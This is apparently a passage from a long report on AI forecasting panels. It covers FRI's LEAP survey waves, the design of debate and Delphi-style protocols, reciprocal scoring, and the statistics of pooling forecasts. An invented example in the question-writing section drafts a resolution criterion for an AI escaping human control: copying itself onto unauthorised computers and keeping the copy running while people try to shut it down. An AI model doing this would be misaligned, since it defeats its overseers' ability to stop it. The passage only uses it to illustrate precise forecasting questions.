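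We can't now recover what the experts believed, because nobody knows which question each of them answered. The scenario description ran three and a half pages and did not repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, the superforecaster who had commented on the 2023 study, took part in the survey and admitted misreading it.

FRI corrected the white paper and, by 25 November 2025, the launch announcement too. Karger defended predicting the panel's verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas FRI can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. He also thought it useful to ask a stubborn person what their peers will say, since this separates the peers' likely judgment from that person's own. titotal replied that a single number cannot separate the two judgments. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or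 may think the panel will vote at random whatever happens. FRI could solve this by first asking how likely the scenario itself is, then adding a question that it can score.

The error affected one of 18 questions, and both sides agreed that the report's main findings did not depend on it. But FRI had used the figure to contrast its experts with the heads of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Readers had no better estimate of how likely the experts thought this was.

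Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was not slow. It included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, while Metaculus users did not expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panelists who expected less progress still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, and the label may have led others to treat that progress as the minimum to expect. One of the survey's authors replied that some people thought, on the contrary, that the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, people disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as about 2030, and the question did not separate the two disagreements.

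### Nine months without a debate

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat an earlier question. It asked where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are a "technology of the decade", at level 7. Electricity is a technology of the century, at level 8, agriculture one of the millennium, at level 9, and the rise of humans one of the epoch, at level 10. Panelists spread 100% across the levels, from which the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the level each person expected on average. These are the group averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters:

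| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Both groups in LEAP raised their forecasts over nine months. The superforecasters, who had started lower, moved about twice as far as the experts and ended almost exactly where the experts had begun. The gap between the groups fell by more than half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, both groups had lowered their forecasts of extinction from AI.

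That does not mean news is more persuasive than debate. The scale measures both good and bad impact, so a panelist can move up it without becoming more worried. Its levels are also ranks, but averaging them treats the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans. The superforecasters' change is still visible without averaging. In 2025, the level most of­ten chosen as most likely was "technology of the decade", with 38% of superforecasters. In 2026, it was "technology of the century", with 43%. Among experts, the share who chose "century" rose from 38% to 53%.

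About 74% of individuals finished within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people can remember how they divided 100% among ten levels nine months earlier. FRI could measure the noise by asking a random sample of the panel the same question again after two weeks, when little would have happened to change anyone's mind.

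FRI's summary of the wave doesn't include the panelists' reasons for their revisions, so the cause is uncertain, though events are the obvious candidate. Another survey question concerned METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, so they may also have had more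 to correct.

The wave also asked about AGI, which FRI defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. This is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, but it is at least a probability.

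The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI will ever arrive. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. FRI's headline that the median expert expects AGI by 2050 leaves out that assumption. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 0.8 × 75%, or 60%. That person would therefore reach even odds sometime between 2050 and 2065.

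In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected an advanced AI system to arrive 14 years later than experts did. The definitions and the people differ, so the dates don't measure how anyone's opinion changed. But they do make it harder to attribute the dispute about AI risk to superforecasters expecting powerful AI much later.

### Why the gap is smaller than on extinction

Experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI eight times the probability that superforecasters did. No gap between the two groups in the table of LEAP forecasts is nearly that large, partly because the questions are of a different kind. LEAP panelists see past data where it exists, such as the share of trips that self-driving cars already make, and two people who start from the same figure and expect some growth will usually make fairly similar forecasts. The tournament's two groups also agreed where they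 had past data to work from, as with asteroids.

LEAP's experts are also a different group. The ninth wave asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. These were the median experts' probabilities:

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

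The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. A typical LEAP expert's overall forecast probably lies between 2% and 10%, since the risk under moderate progress should fall between the risks under slow and rapid progress. That would be lower than the tournament's figure, even though AI advanced a great deal in the intervening four years. The most likely explanation is that LEAP sought prominent computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, while the tournament appealed to people who had studied existential risk. If the tournament had recruited as LEAP did, its gap might have been smaller from the start.

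How much smaller is unclear, because FRI's summary gives no matching median for superforecasters. Readers also cannot combine the table's two rows into a single forecast without knowing how likely each scenario is, and the flawed question in the first wave cannot be used to estimate that.

The severity of the outcome also matters. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The typical forecaster in both groups thought such an event was more likely than not by 2050, most commonly through AI errors in critical infrastructure or through cyberattacks. Panelists who thought deaths would never reach 10% of humanity often argued that smaller disasters would come first and force governments to act, a view compatible with expecting AI to be both powerful and dangerous. In the eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters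 expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

Experts and superforecasters also differ on how much rapid AI progress would benefit people. In the tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress was slow, but 500,000 if it was rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but their two forecasts were closer together. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would be enough, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting existing ones. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration made a similar argument about extinction, that even a capable AI would face many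 obstacles when acting in the world.

### Disagreement about speed and disagreement about effects

FRI has also brought experts and accurate forecasters together on single subjects. In 2025 it ran a pilot with METR on whether AI would speed up AI research, and in July of that year it published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. A larger study of the economy has since tried to measure which kind of disagreement matters more.

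Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked how fast AI would improve, what would then happen to growth, productivity, employment and inequality, and how governments should respond. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) lists 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong records of accuracy, and 401 members of the public among the participants.

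Two economists can disagree about growth because one expects more capable AI, or because they expect equally capable AI to affect growth differently. Suppose the first gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance and expects annual growth of 2.5% with it and 2% without it. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.1%. The second gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of 7% with it and 2% without it, so the overall forecast is 3.5%, which is 1.4 points higher.

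The two economists disagree mainly about what rapid progress would do to growth. If the first adopted the second's probability of rapid progress, the first's forecast would rise only to 2.15%, leaving nearly the whole gap. If the first instead adopted the second's view of the effect on growth, the forecast would rise to 3%, leaving a gap of half a point.

A variance decomposition applies the same reasoning to a whole group by splitting the spread of its forecasts into a part due to beliefs about progress and a part due to beliefs about effects. Karger and colleagues found that the experts, like the invented pair, disagreed about the economy mainly because they held different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

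This agrees with the tournament, where doubts about whether AGI would arrive could not explain most of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts. It also helps explain why capability milestones made such poor cruxes in 2023. When AI passes another test, an economist learns something about how fast AI is progressing, but most of the dispute was about AI's effects. Evidence about effects, such as changes in output and wages in the first industries to adopt very capable AI, takes longer to arrive.

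The groups differed on policy as well as in their forecasts. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining workers. The public supported both these and broader measures, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Agreeing on a growth forecast might not resolve that difference, because people who expect the same economy can still disagree about what the government owes those who lose their jobs.

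## Designing question writing and rebuttal rounds

Organisers of a new panel have to make most design choices before the first forecast, because a control group, which FRI's debates lacked, and most other safeguards are hard to add afterwards. These choices also matter to regulators. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating systemic risk without defining them. It lists getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as one of the remaining difficulties.

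### Recruiting the panel

Whether organisers should choose people by expertise or by opinion depends on what they want to learn. They should draw AI researchers and superforecasters at random from a defined list for each group if they want to know what those groups believe. Testing whether argument changes minds requires people who disagree, with some who are worried about AI and some who are not in both professions. Very worried superforecasters may be scarce, so organisers may have to settle for those more worried than most of their colleagues.

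Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy. But some knowledge seems necessary. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. Superforecasters should therefore get a technical briefing before they debate technical questions about AI.

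Rowe and Wright recommend discussion groups of five to 20 people with varied knowledge. In the reef study, groups of five to nine did as well as the pooled estimates of all 58 people who finished. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that groups of up to 19 who exchange written reasons become overloaded or lose interest. Starting with ten to 12 people allows for dropouts, since about a quarter of the reef study's participants left within five weeks.

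A study needs several such groups, plus a control group that doesn't debate. In the 2023 results, the concerned camp's log odds fell by 0.27 on average, and the individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, each arm of a trial needs about 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)² people for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A trial would therefore have needed about 32 concerned people in each arm if debate had caused the whole fall, and about 127 if it had caused half. FRI had 11 concerned participants. A trial would need even more people than this formula gives because people who debate together influence each other.

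The control group should forecast on the same dates, write reasons and follow the news, but see nobody else's forecasts or arguments. This group is needed because answering a second time can itself affect the results. Rowe and Wright cite experiments in which people who simply answered again did at least as well as people who had seen feedback from their group. Organisers can assign people to the control group at random within each profession and camp, and let them debate after the study so that they don't miss out.

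Both camps should also do the same amount of work. Paying everyone for the same number of hours and letting each camp choose a fixed-length reading list for the other would be fairer than the 2023 arrangement.

### Writing a question both sides accept

Each camp drafts a question, and the other camp tries to find fault with it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this produces better questions than a neutral staff would write. The argument for it is that ordinary checking often fails, as it did with LEAP's scenario question. In the reef study, the agencies that collected the data had reviewed the wording, yet two of the 14 questions proved ambiguous. Another question could never be scored because, during the survey, officials changed how they recorded stranded turtles.

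As an invented example, the process might start from the claim "AI will soon be able to escape human control", which doesn't specify a date, a test or who will judge the result.

The concerned camp proposes the question "Will a credible evaluator report by the end of 2028 that an AI can replicate autonomously?" The skeptics object that "credible" lets their opponents pick the judge, and that copying a file inside a test computer might count as replication. They instead propose "By the end of 2028, will an AI copy itself onto computers outside its developer's control and survive there for a year?" The concerned camp answers that a copy that took engineers a month to remove would be alarming but would count as "no". A copy that escaped during 2028 would also count as "no", because it could not survive a full year before the deadline.

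The two camps might then agree on this text:

> Will an evaluator on the attached list publish a report by 31 December 2028 stating that an AI system completed the following task in at least three of ten attempts, without human help after the first instruction? In each successful attempt, the system must (a) obtain computing power that the evaluator had not given it, (b) run a working copy of itself there, and (c) keep the copy running for 72 hours while three or more people try to shut it down.

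FRI's 2023 question about dangerous abilities left evaluators to decide what counted as "effective". This version replaces that judgment with counts and durations. The thresholds are arbitrary, but both sides accept them before they know the result.

Next, the camps invent awkward cases, and every participant privately decides whether each one counts as a "yes". Where people disagree, the organisers add a ruling to the text:

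| Imagined case | Ruling |
|---|---|
| The test takes place on a simulated network | Counts, unless the evaluator deliberately planted a weakness |
| A person told the system to copy itself | Counts, because the question is about ability |
| The system obtains computing power in one attempt and resists shutdown in another | Does not count |
| An evaluator sees all three abilities but keeps the report secret | Does not count, so forecasters must allow for secrecy |
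| An evaluator publishes a success and later withdraws it | The version in force on 31 March 2029 decides |
| Every listed evaluator has closed | The arbiter names a replacement or cancels the question |

The ruling on instructions shows that the original claim contained two questions. Skeptics who doubt that AI would seek power unprompted would need a second question, about a system that did these things without being told to.

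Questions about a policy's effects need careful wording, because a forecast conditional on a policy also reflects whatever led the government to adopt it. To isolate the effect of a mask mandate on COVID-19 deaths, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking for a forecast of deaths if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed, then comparing it with a forecast for the world as it is. A panel could ask about AI licensing in the same way.

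Finally, both camps sign the text and the organisers post a dated copy. If the meaning of a question later changes, the organisers should cancel the forecasts already made, because otherwise forecasters who correct a misreading will seem to have been persuaded. One participant in the reef study cut an estimate of 60 starfish to 0.6 after noticing a mistake, and Hemming and colleagues attribute the largest improvements mostly to clearer wording.

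### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Delphi and IDEA are two established methods that combine private forecasts with an exchange of views. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, designed Delphi in the 1950s to get the benefits of a meeting without its social pressures. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a later variant that allows more discussion.

| | Delphi | IDEA |
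|---|---|---|
| First answers | Private, by questionnaire | Private, with a lowest, highest and best estimate, and the person's confidence in the range |
| What people see next | The group's average or median, sometimes with reasons | Everyone's estimates and comments, without names |
| Contact | Only through the organiser | Discussion led by a facilitator, to clear up wording and examine evidence |
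| Rounds | Usually two or three | Two |
| Result | Average or median of the last answers | Average of the second answers |

In the IDEA protocol, participants state how confident they are in each range they give, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow and stating their confidence reduces this tendency. The facilitator then converts every range to the same confidence level. If someone's best estimate is 10, with 60% confidence in a range of 6 to 14, the 80% range extends 4 × 80/60 = 5.3 on either side, from 4.7 to 15.3.

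The evidence on whether Delphi improves accuracy is favourable but not strong. Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which it did better than averaging the estimates of people who never interacted, two in which it did worse and two ties. Against ordinary meetings, they count five wins, one loss and one tie. An earlier version of the comparison with meetings included two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, removed them, which left three wins, one loss and two ties. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

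Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups and had them estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000. The average error was 5.6 percentage points with Delphi, 7.1 with prediction markets and 7.2 in face-to-face meetings. It was 5.9 in nominal groups, whose members answer alone, talk and then answer alone again. With only 11 groups for each method, these differences could be due to chance. Only Delphi significantly improved on a simple average of the students' first estimates. The questions also had known answers, so the results may not apply to experts forecasting AI.

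The reef study is the more realistic test of IDEA. Of the 44 people who revised a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical person improved on 67% of the questions they revised, but the typical group improved on only 52%. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group, they can't tell whether discussion helped or people did better because it was their second attempt.

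### The rebuttal rounds

After the first private forecast, participants write down their most important reasons, and the organisers circulate these without the forecasts. Rowe and Wright tested this approach in an earlier experiment where some people simply answered again, some saw the group's average, and some read other people's reasons without the average. Those who read reasons were less inclined to change their answers, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to be improvements. A panel may therefore be working well even if its forecasts change little, and convergence after members see a median may only reflect conformity.

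Each participant then restates an opponent's case, and the opponent either approves the summary or returns it with corrections. This is a stricter test of understanding than the one in 2023, which relied on the judgment of FRI's staff. No experiment seems to have tested whether this step makes forecasts more accurate. Its main use is to rule out misunderstanding as the reason if the camps still disagree at the end.

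Each person then rebuts the opponent's strongest argument in, for example, 300 words, and the opponent has three days to reply. Short deadlines matter because slow replies hampered the debate in the 2022 tournament. A moderator checks factual claims and, like the facilitator of the reef study, asks the people with the highest and lowest forecasts to explain their reasoning.

How well a rebuttal is justified may matter more than whether its argument is new. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that the support people voice during a discussion strongly predicts how the group's opinion will shift. The link is stronger when speakers justify their statements well, but not when their arguments are new. This is only a correlation, and people may voice support for a view because the group is already moving towards it. Still, the finding fits poorly with the theory that only new arguments should move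 a well-informed person. Some participants may never have properly considered arguments they had heard many times.

For the second private forecast, participants choose a reason for any change from a fixed list:

- they had misread the question or made a typing mistake
- they learned a new fact
- an argument persuaded them
- they gave weight to other people's forecasts
- something happened in the news
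- they found an error in their own reasoning

All six appear among the explanations people gave in 2023. Two coders who don't know a person's camp should check the choice against the written explanation. The control group should use the same list. If its members cite the news as often and move as far as the people who debated, the debate probably had little effect.

Two or three rounds of forecasts are usually enough. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, and in another it stopped improving after the fourth. Participants also tend to drop out after each round. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus on people who have fundamental reasons for disagreeing, as the camps in the AI debate do.

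### Conformity, status and shared errors

Discussion can make a group less accurate even when it leads people to agree. Suppose the right answer is 20%, one person says 10% and another says 30%. Their average is right. If the first persuades the second, both say 10%, and the average is wrong by ten points.

Private forecasts are the best protection against conformity, because people can disagree or change their minds without embarrassment. They offer little protection if the organisers show the group's median before the second forecast, so the median should stay hidden until the end. A moderator can also ask for evidence against the majority view.

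A famous AI researcher may sway a panel by reputation alone. Pseudonyms prevent this, but they also hide useful information, such as whether the person describing how companies train large models has ever trained one. The moderator could confirm relevant experience without revealing names. Video calls make anonymity much harder, but they may still be worth having, since the students in Graefe and Armstrong's study preferred methods that let them talk in person. However, the students who met face to face had the least confidence in their group's answers, and those who used Delphi had the most.

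Once people have read the same arguments, no procedure can make their errors independent again. Organisers can only preserve the private first forecasts and run several groups that have no contact, so that a mistake in one does not spread to the rest. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, also note that members tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only they know, and that some do less work as the group grows. A moderator can counter both problems by asking each person for a fact that nobody else has posted.

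These dangers may be smaller on AI panels than in ordinary committees. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink, and the typical participant revised only three of 13 best estimates. FRI's camps barely moved towards each other. Conformity within a camp is probably the greater risk, because participants put so much weight on their peers' opinions. That is a reason to put both camps in every discussion group.

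### Paying for forecasts that nobody can score

Organisers can pay for accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years. For questions about 2100, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that have no contact.
2. Members of each team share research and discuss the question among themselves.
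3. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast.
4. The organisers calculate both medians and pay people more the closer they came, measured by squared distance. If the other team's median is 4%, a prediction of 5% misses by 1 squared point and a prediction of 10% misses by 36.

In theory, people can best predict what careful strangers will conclude by studying the question carefully themselves. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

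But people could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after serious work. In each case, anyone who changed their answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too.

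That solution assumes that everyone who works hard on a question will reach the same answer. The 2023 collaboration showed that this isn't true of AI risk, so a participant's best prediction would depend mainly on who was on the other team.

In the experimental test, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York. Karger and colleagues randomly told them that prizes would depend on accuracy, on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, or on luck. The superforecasters answered the same questions. Scores are in standard deviations from the control group's average error, and lower is better:

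| Prize depended on | People | Median score, central estimate | Median score, full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck (control group) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Accuracy (the superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat the control condition. It matched ordinary accuracy rewards for central estimates and was slightly but significantly worse for the full range. However, the superforecasters being predicted were competing for accuracy prizes on real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work hard to predict a panel that is rewarded for accuracy, but not that two teams will stay close to the truth when each is rewarded only for predicting the other.

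A second study comes closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecasts of 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021 were too low. The country recorded about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The teams could have read the same epidemiological models, which would explain both their agreement and their shared error.

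The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for guessing the consensus even when they think it is wrong. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the average difference was only 15%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from one another.

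They also consider a forecaster who knows something that the other team may have missed. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to shift the median. The calculation doesn't apply to confidential knowledge from inside an AI company, which the other team has almost no chance of finding, so reciprocal scoring would discourage experts from using the knowledge the organisers invited them for.

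A mixed panel should ask for each person's own belief separately, as the tournament did, and treat that as the main result. It can also use reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts separately, to reward careful study of the other group's views.

### A protocol and what to publish

A panel along these lines could run for about eight weeks:

1. Register the design, the analysis and the smallest change that would matter.
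2. Recruit worried and unworried people from both professions, and assign them at random to debate or to the control group.
3. Have each camp draft questions and attack the other's drafts. Test the wording on imagined cases, then freeze it.
4. Give everyone the same paid hours and each camp a reading list chosen by the other.
5. Collect private forecasts and reasons from everyone.
6. Divide the debaters into separate groups of ten to 12, with both camps in each, and circulate reasons under pseudonyms, without numbers.
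7. Have participants restate an opponent's case until the opponent approves it.
8. Exchange one written rebuttal and one reply, with a moderator checking facts.
9. Collect second private forecasts from everyone, with a coded reason for each change.
10. Compare the debaters' changes with the control group's, then let the control group debate.
11. Ask everyone again after six months, to see whether the changes lasted.

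Other researchers can check the results only if the organisers publish at least the following:

- how many people they invited, how each participant qualified, and who dropped out of which group and when
- the frozen questions, the rulings on imagined cases and a log of every later clarification
- each person's first and last forecasts under a pseudonym, with profession, camp and group
- the reasons for every change, and how often the two coders agreed
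- hours worked, reading lists, payment rules and the moderators' instructions
- changes in both percentage points and log odds, for the debaters and the control group
- the outcome and score of each question once it resolves

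## When combining two groups reduces error

A panel that follows such a protocol ends with two forecasts, one from the experts and one from the superforecasters. Anyone who needs a single number must choose between them or pool them. Whether pooling helps depends on how accurate each group is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### The best weight

Suppose both groups forecast a quantity, such as the percentage of work hours in which people will use AI in 2030, and both are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero over many questions. Let s1 and s2 be the spreads (standard deviations) of the two groups' errors, and let r be the correlation between those errors, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

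If the first group gets weight w1 and the second gets the rest, the variance (squared spread) of the pooled forecast's error is

w1² × s1² + (1 − w1)² × s2² + 2 × w1 × (1 − w1) × r × s1 × s2

The best weight makes this as small as possible. At the minimum, a tiny change in w1 makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

2 × w1 × s1² − 2 × (1 − w1) × s2² + 2 × (1 − 2 × w1) × r × s1 × s2 = 0

Solving for w1 gives a formula that the economists Bates and Granger published in 1969:

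w1 = (s2² − r × s1 × s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2)

The second group's weight has the same denominator and a numerator of s1² − r × s1 × s2. If the first group is more accurate, the second group's weight is therefore positive only when r is below s1/s2. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues give the same condition in *The forecast combination puzzle*.

With s1 = 10 and s2 = 15, the limit is 10/15, or 0.67. The table keeps both weights between 0% and 100%:

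| Correlation r | Best weight on the better group | Spread with the best weight | Spread with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 8.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 77% | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 10.0 | 11.9 |

When the correlation between the two groups' errors (r) is 0.3, the best weighted average has a smaller spread than the better group's 10, but a simple average does slightly worse than that group alone. A simple average beats the better group only when r is below 0.25.

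At r = 0.8, the unrestricted formula gives the better group a weight of 124% and the weaker group a weight of −24%. The weaker group tends to make the same errors as the better one, only larger, so the gap between their forecasts is a clue to which way both are wrong. If the better group says 40 and the weaker one says 50, the best estimate is about 38. Few people would trust this calculation without knowing r and both spreads very precisely.

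In practice, organisers have to estimate the weights from past questions. Claeskens and colleagues show that when the weights are estimated from separate data, the pooled variance grows by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the forecasts. In the example with r = 0.3, the variance of the gap is 235. If the estimated weight is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.27, the pooled spread rises from 9.3 to 10.2, which is no better than equal weights. This helps explain why simple averages so often beat sophisticated ones. AI panels have few resolved questions, so their estimated weights would be unreliable.

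Organisers may not know which group is better. Picking one by coin toss would give an overall spread of 12.7 in this example, so equal weights are clearly better even at r = 0.8. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) similarly concludes that pooling is almost always safer than trying to pick the best forecaster, unless one can identify that person with certainty.

### Bracketing and shared bias

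Suppose the true answer is 30 and the two groups forecast 20 and 36. They miss by 10 and 6, or 8 on average, but the average of their forecasts is 28, which misses by 2. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls this bracketing, because the forecasts fall on either side of the truth. If the groups had forecast 36 and 44, they would have missed by 6 and 14. The average of their forecasts, 40, would have missed by 10, the same as the groups' average error, and the better group's forecast alone would have been more accurate.

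On a yes-or-no question, two probabilities can't bracket the outcome, because the outcome is either 0% or 100% and no forecast can fall beyond those limits. They can only bracket the probability that a perfectly reasonable forecaster would give on the available evidence, which nobody can observe. It is therefore easier to establish a low r over many questions than to establish bracketing on one.

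Under squared error, which the Brier score uses, averaging helps even without bracketing. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) cites the social scientist Scott Page's rule that the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. For the forecasts of 36 and 44, that is 116 − 16 = 100. Whenever members disagree, the average forecast therefore has a lower squared error than the members do on average, though the best member may still be more accurate.

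Averaging two groups' forecasts at least partly cancels opposite biases. If the 2022 tournament's experts overestimated the risk of extinction and the superforecasters underestimated it, an average might be better than either forecast. But both forecasts could also be too high, or both too low, and no average can remove an error that both groups share. Both groups gave AI a low chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, so every weighted average of their forecasts was low too.

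### How the best mix changes with the size of the panel

Each group's forecast combines the forecasts of many people. Part of each person's error is shared with others of the same type, perhaps because they read the same papers, and the rest is individual. Averaging more people of one type shrinks the individual part towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared part.

Lamberson and Page (2012) found in *Optimal Forecasting Groups* that the best mix therefore depends on the panel's size. In a small group, the more accurate type should be in the majority. In a large group, the majority should come from the type whose members' errors have the lowest covariance, meaning the smallest shared part, even if they are less accurate individually.

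As an invented example, suppose one specialist has an error variance of 100, of which 60 is shared with other specialists. One generalist has a variance of 225, of which only 30 is shared with other generalists. Specialists' errors are unrelated to generalists'. If the panel takes a simple average of everyone's forecasts, the results are:

| Size of panel | Best mix | Spread of best mix | Specialists only | Generalists only |
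|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 specialists, 1 generalist | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| 30 | 11 specialists, 19 generalists | 5.0 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

A group of only the specialists is hardly more accurate with 30 people than with three, because they share most of their error. Groups of real forecasters also seem to stop improving much after the first few members. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* reports that, in surveys about growth and inflation, most of the benefit of adding economists came from the first five to ten.

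Keck and Tang (2020) found a similar advantage for mixed groups in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*. They asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. Some had seven seconds per question and were told to follow their intuition, while others had unlimited time and were told to reason carefully. The average correlation between two people's errors was 0.18 among the careful thinkers, 0.07 among the intuitive ones and −0.03 between a careful thinker and an intuitive one. Mixed pairs missed by an average of 141 years, compared with 150 for careful pairs and 159 for intuitive pairs. Mixed crowds of 48 missed by 52 years, compared with 88 and 82 for the two kinds of unmixed crowd. AI experts and superforecasters follow much of the same news, so their errors are probably more closely correlated than those of Keck and Tang's two groups.

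A simple average of all the experts and superforecasters in LEAP's first three waves would give the experts 85% of the weight only because FRI recruited more of them. It is better to combine the forecasts within each group first and then choose how much weight each group gets. Nobody has established which group has the larger shared error on AI. The tournament's experts often belonged to the same community, but many superforecasters had similar training and had worked together in teams.

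Panels that recruit their own members may drift away from the best mix. *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics* (Heidari, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) extends Lamberson and Page's model to teams that value accuracy but dislike internal disagreement. In the model, such teams can stop adding people from the smaller group too early, and a team that starts out lopsided may add only members of the majority. Organisers who let panelists recommend colleagues, as LEAP did, should set a quota for each group.

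### Bias, noise and missing information

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts and illustrates them with two tosses of a fair coin. The right probability of two heads is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. Another sees an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the first toss and says 50% or 0% depending on the result, which is noise. A third sees the real first toss and also says 50% or 0%, but this variation reflects partial information about the outcome.

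Satopää and colleagues analyzed forecasts that Good Judgment Project volunteers made 30 days before questions resolved. They estimated that removing all noise would cut Brier scores by about 50%, removing bias would cut them by about 25%, and supplying the missing information would account for the rest.

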